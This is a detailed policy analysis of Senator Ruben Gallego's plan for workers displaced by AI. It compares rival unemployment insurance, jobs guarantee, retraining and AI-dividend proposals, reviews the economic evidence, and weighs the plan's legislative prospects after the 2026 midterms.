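Jon Riches of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, argues that minimum wage increases usually raise unemployment and lower wages in the long run. The California studies all found that pay rose, which contradicts his claim about wages, at least over two years. Arizona's record doesn't support his claim about unemployment. Voters approved an increase in 2016 that took the state minimum from $8.05 to $12 by 2020, and unemployment was slightly lower in 2019 than before the increase began. But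 the country was in a boom then, and $12 was much easier for employers to meet than $20 would be.

Mike Huckins of the Greater Phoenix Chamber is concerned about entry-level workers, and would rather improve skills, housing and child care. Zipperer notes that nine in ten of the people who would get a raise are at least 20 years old, but that doesn't address Huckins's concern about who might not get hired. An employer that must pay $20 has good reason to choose an applicant with experience over one without. The lower rate for new hires under 20 would help teenagers at first, since an employer could pay them $12 for 90 days when the ordinary minimum reached $20, but it would not help a 22-year-old graduate looking for a first job.

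## How does the plan differ from other proposals for workers displaced by AI?

Gallego would offer displaced workers a public job and try to slow the automation that displaces them. Most rival proposals would instead pay people more while they look for work or train for it, and several would tax technology companies to cover part of the cost. The evidence for higher unemployment benefits is fairly good, while retraining has a mixed record. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paying job, did well in its best American test but gets much less attention.

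### One worker under each plan

A 45-year-old claims processor in Phoenix who earns $60,000 a year, or about $1,154 a week, would get little under current law if her employer automated her job of checking medical bills against insurance policies. Arizona has capped unemployment benefits at $320 a week since 2022 and pays them for up to 24 weeks when unemployment is low, so she could collect at most $7,680.

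The table shows what she could expect under each alternative, assuming her pay was steady all year and any public job would be full-time.

| Proposal | What she would receive | Who would pay | Main open point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | A public job, worth $41,600 a year if it paid $20 an hour; larger unemployment benefits | Data centers, AI companies and firms that automate | Wage, eligibility and size of the benefits |
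| Kelly | $865 a week for 26 weeks; a chance at paid training | Large technology companies | How much the taxes would raise |
| Wyden | Up to $865 a week for 26 weeks; more while she retrains | Employers, federal taxpayers and data centers | How long the retraining payments last |
| Pressley | A public job worth at least $52,000 a year | Probably federal taxpayers | A resolution can't create the jobs |
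| Republicans | A grant for a short course, if her household income is low enough | Federal taxpayers | Whether more would follow |
| Sanders | The same dividend as other taxpayers | Shareholders of AI companies | Size of the dividend |

### Higher unemployment benefits

Kelly introduced his Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026, two weeks before Gallego released his plan. It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous pay for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The claims processor would get $22,500 in total, nearly three times Arizona's current maximum. The money would come from three taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits". The Treasury would also advance the AI Horizon Fund $30 billion, which the fund would repay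 over time.

That $30 billion would cover 26 weeks at her rate for about 1.3 million people and leave nothing for the fund's other purposes. Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise each year. The advertising tax would probably be the most dependable of these taxes, because it applies to a business that already earns a lot.

Kelly's bill would also fund "service-to-career" programs, which pay people while they prepare for work that depends on judgment, trust or being physically present. Gene Sperling, endorsing the bill in Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), points out that these programs would be useful to graduates who can't get a first job. The claims processor might use one to move into patient support at a hospital, but because the programs would be funded by grants,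 she wouldn't be entitled to a place.

Kelly's 2025 roadmap, which previewed his bill, differed from other Democrats' approach. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* described it as a move away from strict regulation of AI development and toward redistribution, though with little detail. Gallego's plan combines redistribution with limits on how employers may use AI.

Wyden's proposal is more detailed. He released the draft in October with three other Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a state would pay at least 75% of a worker's average weekly earnings in her best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. The claims processor earned $15,000 in her best quarter, so 75% would be $865 a week. The maximum would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly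 wage, so she would be sure of the full $865 only where that average was about $1,300 or more. In a state with an average of $1,000, the maximum could be as low as $667.

The draft also makes part-time work more worthwhile. States would have to ignore earnings of up to a third of the weekly benefit, or $288 for her. If she earned $400 a week part-time and the state deducted the rest dollar for dollar, her benefit would fall by only $112, giving her a total of about $1,150 a week, almost exactly her old pay. States would have until January 2028 to make these changes, which is too late for somebody laid off now.

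For people who need a new occupation, Wyden would create "Transition Wages", paid during retraining. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports up to 26 additional weeks of support, but also cites a Roll Call article saying the income support could last up to two years. If Transition Wages paid her ordinary benefit rate, 26 weeks would be worth $22,500 and two years $90,000. Only the longer period would cover most nursing or technical degrees.

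Benefits could also last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, more than double its current level. AI could eliminate most claims processing jobs without pushing national unemployment close to that level. The draft changes the other triggers for extended benefits too, so shorter extensions may start earlier.

A separate "jobseeker's allowance" would cover people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). It might help graduates who have never had a job, if they were eligible.

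Wyden wants his data center tax to fund worker assistance, but technology companies would not necessarily pay for all of it. States finance regular unemployment benefits through payroll taxes on employers. Unless federal money covered the added cost, Arizona would have to tax employers more for each worker, which is the kind of tax on work that Gallego criticizes.

### Guaranteed jobs and emergency jobs

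Representative Ayanna Pressley's job guarantee resolution is the proposal most similar to Gallego's jobs program. Main Street Independent reports that it calls for locally run jobs paying at least $25 an hour. Full-time work at that rate would pay $52,000 a year, or 87% of the claims processor's old pay. Under a true guarantee, she could start without proving that she lost her old job to AI.

The drawback of that simplicity is the program's size. A guaranteed job at $25 an hour would be a raise for more than half of customer service representatives, and many might leave call centers that still wanted to employ them. Pressley's proposal is also a resolution of a kind that expresses a view but commits Congress to very little, so lawmakers would need a separate bill to create the jobs and pay for them.

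Representative Greg Casar has proposed a more cautious version. In August 2026 he and two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced a bill to protect workers (Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax AI tokens and use the money for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Waiting for mass unemployment avoids drawing workers away from private employers in good times, but it would do nothing for a claims processor displaced by AI while unemployment is as low as it is now.

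*A New Economic Bargain*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, proposes a broader program. Its 20 ideas are for working Americans in general, whereas Kelly, Wyden and Casar wrote their bills with AI in mind.

### What Republicans have proposed

The Trump administration wants to speed up AI development and train people for the jobs that result. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work and to use existing funds to quickly retrain people displaced by AI. President Trump has also set a target of more than a million new apprentices a year. His 2025 tax law extended Pell Grants, federal grants for lower-income students, to job training courses as short as eight weeks.

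The claims processor could use a Pell Grant for a course such as medical equipment repair. A salary of $60,000 might rule her out at first, but a college can take a recent layoff into account. She would get no additional income while she studied, which may decide whether somebody with a mortgage can take the course.

Republicans in Congress have mostly joined Democrats on small bills. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Republican Senators Jim Banks and Jon Husted and Democratic Senators Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper, would track AI layoffs better, improve official forecasts of automation and study a rapid retraining program, according to the workplace news site Allwork.Space. Another bipartisan bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give companies a tax credit worth 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year.

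A company would have to spend about $8,300 on the claims processor's training to get the full credit. She would benefit only if her employer wanted to keep her in a different role. The credit would probably also pay for a good deal of training that companies would have provided anyway, since they need staff who can use the software they are buying.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has worked with Democrat Mark Warner on a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Warner (2026) lists the bill among his own proposals. According to the technology careers site Built In, Hawley justified it by citing a forecast from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20%. A reporting requirement is a very small response if Hawley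 expects job losses close to that forecast.

There is still a reasonable case for starting small. Nobody can yet say how many people AI has displaced, and most laid-off workers find another job without a special program. A large program could spend billions on people who would have been fine without it and tax an industry that contributes a lot to growth. But better counts may not settle the matter. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers at risk, and whether pilots and tax credits could grow fast enough if the disruption came quickly. A reporting law would also miss jobs that employers never advertised.

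### A public share in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would give the public a half stake in large AI companies. AI companies with yearly sales above $200 million would owe a one-time tax, payable in their own shares, Roll Call reports. A company with 100 million shares could issue 100 million new ones to a public fund, halving each existing owner's stake. The fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and spend money on education, health care and housing.

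The argument for public ownership is that AI developers built their products from everyone's work. The findings of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describe AI as "a public resource" whose value comes from generations of books, art, computer code, research and conversations. This justifies some return to the public but not a 50% share, since novelists also draw on centuries of literature and the public doesn't own half of their royalties.

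A better argument for the fund is that it works like insurance. If AI replaces a large share of human work, AI companies will presumably be extremely profitable, and the dividends will be largest when people most need them. If AI disappoints, the dividends will be small but most people will still have jobs. The insurance fails if people lose work while AI companies' profits are low, for example if an investment bubble bursts and causes a recession, or if competition passes most of AI's gains to customers as lower prices.

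The claims processor shouldn't expect much from a dividend in the near term. Paying $1,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $270 billion, and a fund that paid out 4% of its value annually would need nearly $7 trillion to cover that. Her $1,000 would replace little of the $60,000 in wages she lost. A universal dividend is a poor way to help people who have lost their jobs when they are few, but it makes more sense as their number grows. Investors would also wonder whether Congress might repeat a "one-time" tax, and some would put their next project in another country.

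### Does retraining work?

Many of the recent bills are about training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The most relevant precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which paid for training for people who lost jobs to foreign trade and extended their income support while they trained, much as Wyden's Transition Wages would.

In the Labor Department's main evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program Under the 2002 Amendments* (2012), Peter Schochet and colleagues compared TAA participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants earned much less at first because many were in class instead of at work. In the fourth year they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. The program may not have caused all of this gap, since people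 may have joined because they knew their prospects were bad in ways that a statistical match on age, schooling and past pay can't detect.

Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some of the federal investigators who certified groups of workers for TAA approved many more than others, and groups were assigned to investigators almost at random. Hyman could therefore compare workers who were approved largely through luck with workers who were not approved. Among about 300,000 displaced workers in Census Bureau data, those with approval earned around $50,000 more in total over ten years, even though they gave up about $10,000 in wages while they trained.

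Hyman's design is the more convincing of the two, and it suggests that TAA was better than its reputation. But the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, perhaps because the new skills lost their value. This is a concern for workers displaced by AI, because AI could take over their new occupations faster than imports did.

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied people closer to the claims processor's age in *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* (2005). They linked 14 years of earnings records to community college records in Washington state. For displaced workers aged 35 or older, a year of classes raised long-term earnings by about 8% for men and 10% for women. If the claims processor could get a job at $45,000 right away, a year of study would cost her $45,000 in wages and then add about $4,500 a year, so she would break even at 56, before counting tuition.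 That is worth doing if her new occupation lasts, but it wouldn't be if she were 58, because she would have too few working years left to recover the lost wages.

Help that costs less than training can work as well or better. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), by Kenneth Fortson and colleagues, describes a national trial in 28 areas that randomly assigned jobseekers to different levels of service from the main federal employment program. Help from an employment counselor raised earnings, but adding access to money for training did not raise them further, at least within 30 months.

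The best results come from sectoral training, in which a provider works with employers in one industry and prepares people for specific jobs there. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomized trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found earnings gains of 12% to 34% after training. These programs screened applicants carefully and mostly served low-wage workers, many of whom had never had a good job. Compared with them, someone who earned $60,000 until last month has less to gain from training and more to lose. The programs have also been small, and one that works for 500 carefully chosen people may not work as well for 500,000.

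### Wage insurance

Most of the cost of losing a job comes after the person finds another one. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used decades of Social Security records to follow men who had been with their employer for at least three years. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the next two decades, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8%. If the lower figure applied to the claims processor, she would lose $84,000, and a plan that stops after 26 weeks would cover little of that.

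Wage insurance directly replaces part of this loss. If she took a job at $42,000, her pay would be $18,000 lower, and a scheme that replaced half the difference would pay her $9,000 a year for a limited time. TAA included a version of this, but at 45 she would have been too young for it, because it covered only people aged 50 or older whose new job paid no more than $50,000. It paid at most $10,000 over two years.

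*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, tests the program by comparing people who lost their jobs just before and just after they turned 50, the age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the next two years, and their earnings over four years were about a quarter higher, mainly because they went back to work sooner. The economists estimate that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits.

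A randomized experiment in Canada in the 1990s had weaker results, which Howard Bloom and colleagues describe in *Testing a Re-employment Incentive for Displaced Workers* (1999). The government offered some displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within about six months. The offer raised full-time employment by around 4 percentage points in that period, but the effect faded and total earnings didn't rise. So the American result may depend partly on who qualified, since workers in their fifties often wait longest for a job like the one they lost.

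Critics argue that wage insurance nudges people into worse jobs and lets employers pay less. The American study found little evidence that workers hurt themselves by taking new jobs too quickly. A bigger limitation is that wage insurance only helps workers who can find a new job. It suits the claims processor in a healthy economy, where she can find work but not at her old pay, but it would be almost useless in the collapse that some AI forecasts describe. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Robert Litan, who proposed wage insurance with Lori Kletzer in 2001, sets out a costed plan for "transition insurance" to protect workers against AI disruption.

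### Would higher benefits keep people out of work?

Unemployment benefits do their basic job well, paying for groceries and medical care that families couldn't otherwise afford. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records for *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019) and found that families cut their spending by 12% when benefits ran out, even though they had known the date for months.

Economists usually worry that longer benefits delay people's return to work, and studies have found a moderate delay. In Germany, workers just over certain age limits in their forties qualified for several more months of benefits than slightly younger ones. Johannes Schmieder, von Wachter and Stefan Bender compared the two groups in *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance Over the Business Cycle* (2012) and found that each extra month of benefits kept people out of work about a tenth of a month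 longer. In *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (2018), Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas studied Missouri, which suddenly cut 16 weeks from its maximum in 2011, and found a larger effect of about a quarter of a month per month of benefits. By these figures, 26 extra weeks would delay the average claimant's return to work by two and a half to six and a half weeks.

There is less evidence on the effects of a large increase in the weekly benefit. David Card and colleagues studied a bend in Missouri's benefit formula in *The Effect of Unemployment Benefits on the Duration of Unemployment Insurance Receipt* (2015). A 10% increase in benefits lengthened claims by about 3.5% before the 2008 recession, and by 6.5% to 9% during and after it. Wyden's formula would raise the claims processor's benefit by 170%, from $320 to $865. The Missouri results don't support a confident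 prediction about an increase that large, though Arizona's benefit is so low that some increase is easy to defend.

Even generous unemployment benefits only help workers temporarily. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* supports higher and longer benefits but points out that Congress never designed the system for prolonged disruption or retraining. If employers no longer need claims processors, a year of benefits will ease a laid-off processor's finances but won't bring back demand for her work.

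### Where the plans disagree

The case for each policy depends largely on how long displacement will last. Higher unemployment benefits make sense if displaced workers can find other jobs but need help getting to them. History supports that expectation, because new work has always appeared eventually after technological change, and most people who lose jobs today still find others. Training and wage insurance make sense if the new jobs will be different or worse. Pressley's guarantee and Sanders's fund make the most sense if employers will permanently need fewer people. Supporters of those plans can fairly argue that past machines replaced particular skills, whereas AI keeps getting better at learning new ones, so the next occupation may not be safe either.

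*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, proposes reducing the harm of losing a job for any reason. Lawmakers then wouldn't have to decide first whether AI caused a job loss. A claims processor needs the same help whether the employer went bankrupt or replaced the job with software. This approach is politically weaker because voters are anxious about AI in particular and would rather raise money from technology companies than through a general tax.

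The plans also differ on whether people need work or income. Gallego and Pressley offer work, and the trials in Marienthal and Bangladesh support their view that a job improves people's lives in ways that money doesn't. A job could also come with health insurance, which unemployment benefits don't include. Supporters of cash say a displaced claims processor knows better than an official whether she should train, move, start a business or care for a parent. A state can also send a payment in a week, but it can't create a useful job that quickly.

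Large cash payments don't seem to make most people stop working. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) compares 1,000 lower-income people in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked one to two hours less per week than the others. That reduction would matter in a large program, but it is not the mass withdrawal from work that opponents of basic income often predict. The experiment can't show how people would live if they had no jobs to go back to.

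Gallego's plan differs most from the others in seeking to limit automation itself. Kelly, Wyden and Sanders mostly favor letting employers automate and compensating the people who lose out. Compensation makes more financial sense when software is cheap. If a $5,000 program does the claims processor's work, the insurer saves more than $55,000 a year. The government could tax enough of that to pay her 75% of her salary, or $45,000, for a year, and about $10,000 would remain. In later years, society would keep the whole gain. Banning the software would protect her salary but give up these savings.

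The best argument for slowing automation is that Congress has promised to compensate displaced workers before and failed to do it. Factory workers heard for decades that the gains from trade were large enough to make up for their losses. The gains were real, but Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached only a small share of the people who needed it, and in 2022 Congress let it close to new applicants. Workers who remember that have good reason to prefer a union contract that gives them a say before the software arrives. Slowing automation can also spread out layoffs, and 1,000 claims processors who lose their jobs over five years will find work more easily than 1,000 who lose them in the same month. That supports notice periods and gradual introduction, but not the permanent ban on "complete automation" that Gallego has said he would consider.

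## Could the plan become law?

Very little of the plan could become law before 2029. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, but Donald Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto what they pass. A smaller minimum wage increase or some money for apprenticeships might pass as part of a compromise. The new taxes, the union measures and the limits on automation almost certainly won't become law until a Democrat is president. Even then, most of the plan's rules for employers would need Republican votes in the Senate.

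### What Democrats won, and what they still lack

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, counting two independents who sit with them. NBC News estimates that they will hold about 259 of the 435 House seats (cited in Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). Hakeem Jeffries of New York is the incoming House Speaker. On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, whom progressive groups had backed (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026).

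The Senate can pass a bill by a simple majority, but opponents can block a final vote by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four might attract a dozen, because few senators are near the center. Such a bill would probably not look much like Gallego's plan.

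The veto is harder to overcome. Alhurra's *Vetoes and Filibusters* (2026) explains that the president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

Senate Democrats could weaken or abolish the filibuster by a simple majority vote, but they disagree about whether to, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists five approaches under discussion and notes that the presidential veto could make all of them useless until 2029. Binder doubts that Democrats will abolish the filibuster, because they would gain nothing right away and a future Republican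 majority could use the change against them.

### Which measures could avoid a filibuster

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority. Democrats could lose five of their 56 votes and still win 51 to 49. Losing a sixth would produce a tie, which Vice President JD Vance would break against them.

The minimum wage is the best-known measure to fail the test for reconciliation. Senate rules exclude any provision whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its main purpose. In February 2021 the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, who advises on the rules, found that a $15 minimum wage didn't qualify. It would have affected the budget, but mainly it would have changed what private employers pay. Senator Bernie Sanders forced a vote on it and lost 58 to 42. Eight members of the Democratic caucus voted no, including Kyrsten Sinema, who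 then held the Arizona seat that Gallego won in 2024. A $20 minimum wage might therefore not get even 51 votes from a caucus that will include new senators from Kansas and Texas.

The table sorts the main measures by the votes they would probably need in the Senate. Each would also need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

| Measure | Senate votes | Introduced bill | What states could do alone |
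|---|---|---|---|
| $20 minimum wage | 60 | Gallego's Give America a Raise Act | Set their own minimum |
| Union certification by signed cards; ban on captive audience meetings | 60 | PRO Act covers similar ground | Little for most private-sector workers |
| Taxes on data centers, AI and automation | 51 | Rival bills only | Tax data centers' electricity, as Virginia does |
| Public jobs program | 51 for the funding | Rival bills only | Run their own, within their budgets |
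| Expanded unemployment insurance | 51 for most of the money | Wyden's bill | Raise benefits |
| Limits on automation; duty to bargain over technology | 60 | None known | Regulate particular uses, such as driverless trucks |
| Ban on the largest mergers | 60 | None known | Little |

Reconciliation bills have included jobs programs before. President Biden's Build Back Better bill, which the House passed in 2021, included money for a Civilian Climate Corps modeled on the New Deal's Civilian Conservation Corps. The bill also included fines for employers that break labor law, on the theory that fines count as revenue. It died in the Senate without a public ruling on the fines, so it isn't clear whether that approach would work for any of Gallego's union measures.

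Congress can also attach labor standards to tax breaks. Under the Inflation Reduction Act, which passed by reconciliation in 2022, companies building large wind and solar projects got the full tax credit only if they paid local prevailing wages and used apprentices. A future majority could do something similar for data centers by giving a lower tax rate to owners who hire apprentices. It couldn't use reconciliation to require all employers to bargain over new software, because that rule would have almost no effect on the budget.

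Trump could still veto the bill. He is unlikely to sign one that takes the equipment deduction away from data centers, as Gallego's plan probably would, because his 2025 tax law made that deduction permanent. Binder expects reconciliation to be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool" for the next two years. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects Democrats to pass some popular proposals knowing that Trump will veto them, to show voters what they would do after 2028.

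### What Trump might sign

The last federal minimum wage increase came from a Congress much like the next one. Democrats took over both chambers in January 2007, when President George W. Bush, a Republican, had two years left. The Senate voted 94 to 3 for an increase with tax breaks for small businesses. Congress then attached it to a bill funding the Iraq war, and Bush signed the bill that May. The minimum wage rose from $5.15 to $7.25 over two years.

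That was a 41% increase, while going from $7.25 to $20 would be a 176% increase. A deal in 2027 would therefore have to be much smaller than Gallego's bill. The obvious starting point is a $15 minimum, which Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Peter Welch proposed in 2025. Trump said in a December 2024 interview that $7.25 was very low and that he would consider raising it. But three months later he revoked Biden's order setting a higher minimum for many federal contractors.

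Congress still has to fund the government, and Democrats could use their votes to press for money to expand apprenticeships, which Trump also wants, or for a small trial of public jobs in a few places. Congress would learn more about public jobs from a trial than from another debate about the New Deal.

### Bills and supporters

All unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Gallego will have to reintroduce his minimum wage bill, and the House will have to pass the Faster Labor Contracts Act again unless the Senate acts before then. Gallego does not appear to have introduced a bill for the jobs program, the data center tax or the limits on automation. Blog for Arizona mentions that he introduced the Robin Hood Act in June, which would tax loans to very rich people, but nothing shows that it is part of the October plan.

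The union measures have the best-organized support. On 10 November, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the Congressional Labor Caucus put a stronger PRO Act and a higher minimum wage at the top of their agenda, according to *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* (Gruenberg, 2026). AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler also raised the possibility of extending labor law to domestic and gig workers, which would partly meet Senator Ruben Gallego's goal of bargaining rights for everyone. Bobby Scott of Virginia, who sponsored the PRO Act in the House, is about to chair the House committee that handles it. The House passed an earlier version in 2021, but the Senate never voted on it. Gallego's office calls the act bipartisan, and a few House Republicans have supported it, but it would still need the votes of four Republican senators.

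Schumer, who will soon control the Senate's schedule, has given his strongest support to a rival proposal, Ron Wyden's unemployment insurance bill. The Oregon senator introduced it on 23 October with Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as cosponsors, Blake reports. Schumer does not appear to have made a similar commitment to Gallego's plan.

Wyden is the top Democrat on the Finance Committee and in line to chair it. Gallego's proposed taxes and unemployment benefits would have to go through that committee, and Wyden already has his own version of both. Gallego got no seat on Finance or on the committee that handles labor law when he joined the Senate in 2025. Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator, has gathered a wider range of public supporters for his own AI bill. Kelly's office lists the union leaders as well as former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the civil rights leader Al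 Sharpton and Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If Democrats take up AI and jobs in 2027, they are more likely to start from Wyden's or Kelly's text and borrow from Gallego's.

### What states and agencies could do without Congress

States can already set a $20 minimum wage, and several are close to it. They have much less power over unions, because federal law mostly prevents them from writing their own rules for the private-sector workers it covers. For example, a state can't order Amazon to recognize a union based on signed cards.

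States have more freedom with workers whom federal law doesn't cover. The Economic Policy Institute suggests that they extend bargaining rights to farm workers, gig workers and people who provide child care or health care at home. It also recommends paying unemployment benefits to strikers, as New York and a few other states do, and protecting workers who refuse to attend captive audience meetings. About a dozen states have passed laws on these meetings, but a federal judge blocked California's in 2025, so the others may be blocked too. The Center for American Progress' *State and Local Policymakers Should Raise Standards and Build Power for Workers* offers 21 ideas for states and cities to pursue from 2027.

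A state could also run its own public jobs program. But nearly every state has to balance its budget, and tax revenue falls in a recession, so the money would run short just as more people needed the jobs. Ending right-to-work in Arizona would take a statewide vote, because the rule is in the state constitution.

Federal agencies could carry out parts of the plan under existing law, but Trump appoints their leaders. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, sued a Texas anesthesia group in 2023 for buying up many small competitors. The Labor Department can raise the salary below which employees automatically qualify for overtime pay, but in November 2024 a Texas judge struck down a Biden administration rule raising it to $58,656 a year. Even an administration that supports the plan therefore can't rely on this route.

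Senate Democrats will be able to block Trump's nominees to these agencies on their own. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson that the Senate might consider "none or close to no" Trump nominees over the next two years. That could stop the National Labor Relations Board from gaining members hostile to unions. But the board needs three members to decide cases, so leaving its seats empty would also keep workers waiting for rulings on illegal firings.

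### What voters think

Polls show that Americans are worried about AI and jobs, but they provide little evidence about public support for Gallego's remedies. Over half of Americans think AI does more harm than good, according to a Quinnipiac poll that Mother Jones cited in April 2026, but that result reflects all their concerns about AI, including fake videos and electricity bills. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of adults said AI would lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years. That survey came before most of the developments that the plan responds to. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 found that 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently.

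Unions are popular as well. In an August 2025 Gallup poll, 68% of respondents approved of labor unions. But people can approve of unions without supporting certification by signed cards or a ban on automation. The industry poll in Ohio also showed how much opinion on data centers depends on what the question mentions.

Ballot results are a better guide on the minimum wage, because voters were deciding on a specific law. In November 2024, Missouri and Alaska approved a $15 minimum with about 58% of the vote while also choosing Trump for president. On the same day, Californians narrowly rejected a rise from $16 to $18. Voters in conservative states will support a large increase from a low level, but since California turned down $18, Gallego can't assume $20 would be popular everywhere.

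### A platform for 2028

According to Political Wire, the plan previews a possible presidential campaign, but Gallego told the Washington Post that he also wanted to help shape his party's agenda if Democrats retook the Senate. He added that people should know "where my heart is" on working-class America. In a Semafor interview published the same day, he avoided saying how he would handle 2028, according to Everett. He does not appear to have announced a decision since.

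The jobs plan is part of a series from Gallego. In September he released an education plan for a possible Democratic majority, as Sievers (2026) reports in *‘We can’t just be anti-Trumpers’*. In late November he called for a ban on AI that trains itself, safety tests before companies release new models and a Senate select committee to speed up technology bills, according to Focal News' *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). That committee might speed up the jobs plan's limits on automation, which would otherwise pass through several committees.

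NOTUS wrote in June that Gallego was positioning himself between his party's factions. He supported a $20 minimum wage, which many centrist Democrats avoid, but had not endorsed Sanders's tax on billionaires. Gallego said he "would not be against" Sanders's proposal to take half the shares of large AI companies, but that he needed to do more research. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) describes results that both wings of the party have reason to see as favorable. Voters elected democratic socialists to the House and moderates to Senate seats in states that Trump had carried. Reason also considers the plan unlikely to become law soon, but treats it as a preview of what progressive candidates might offer in 2028.

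Waiting for a new president would reduce what the plan could achieve. If Congress passed the minimum wage bill in early 2029 with the same three-year phase-in, the minimum would reach $20 in 2032 instead of 2030. At 3% inflation, $20 in 2032 would buy about what $16.75 buys now. The delay would hurt the union goal more. To triple by 2035, union density would have to grow about 20% a year from 2029, compared with 13% a year from 2026.
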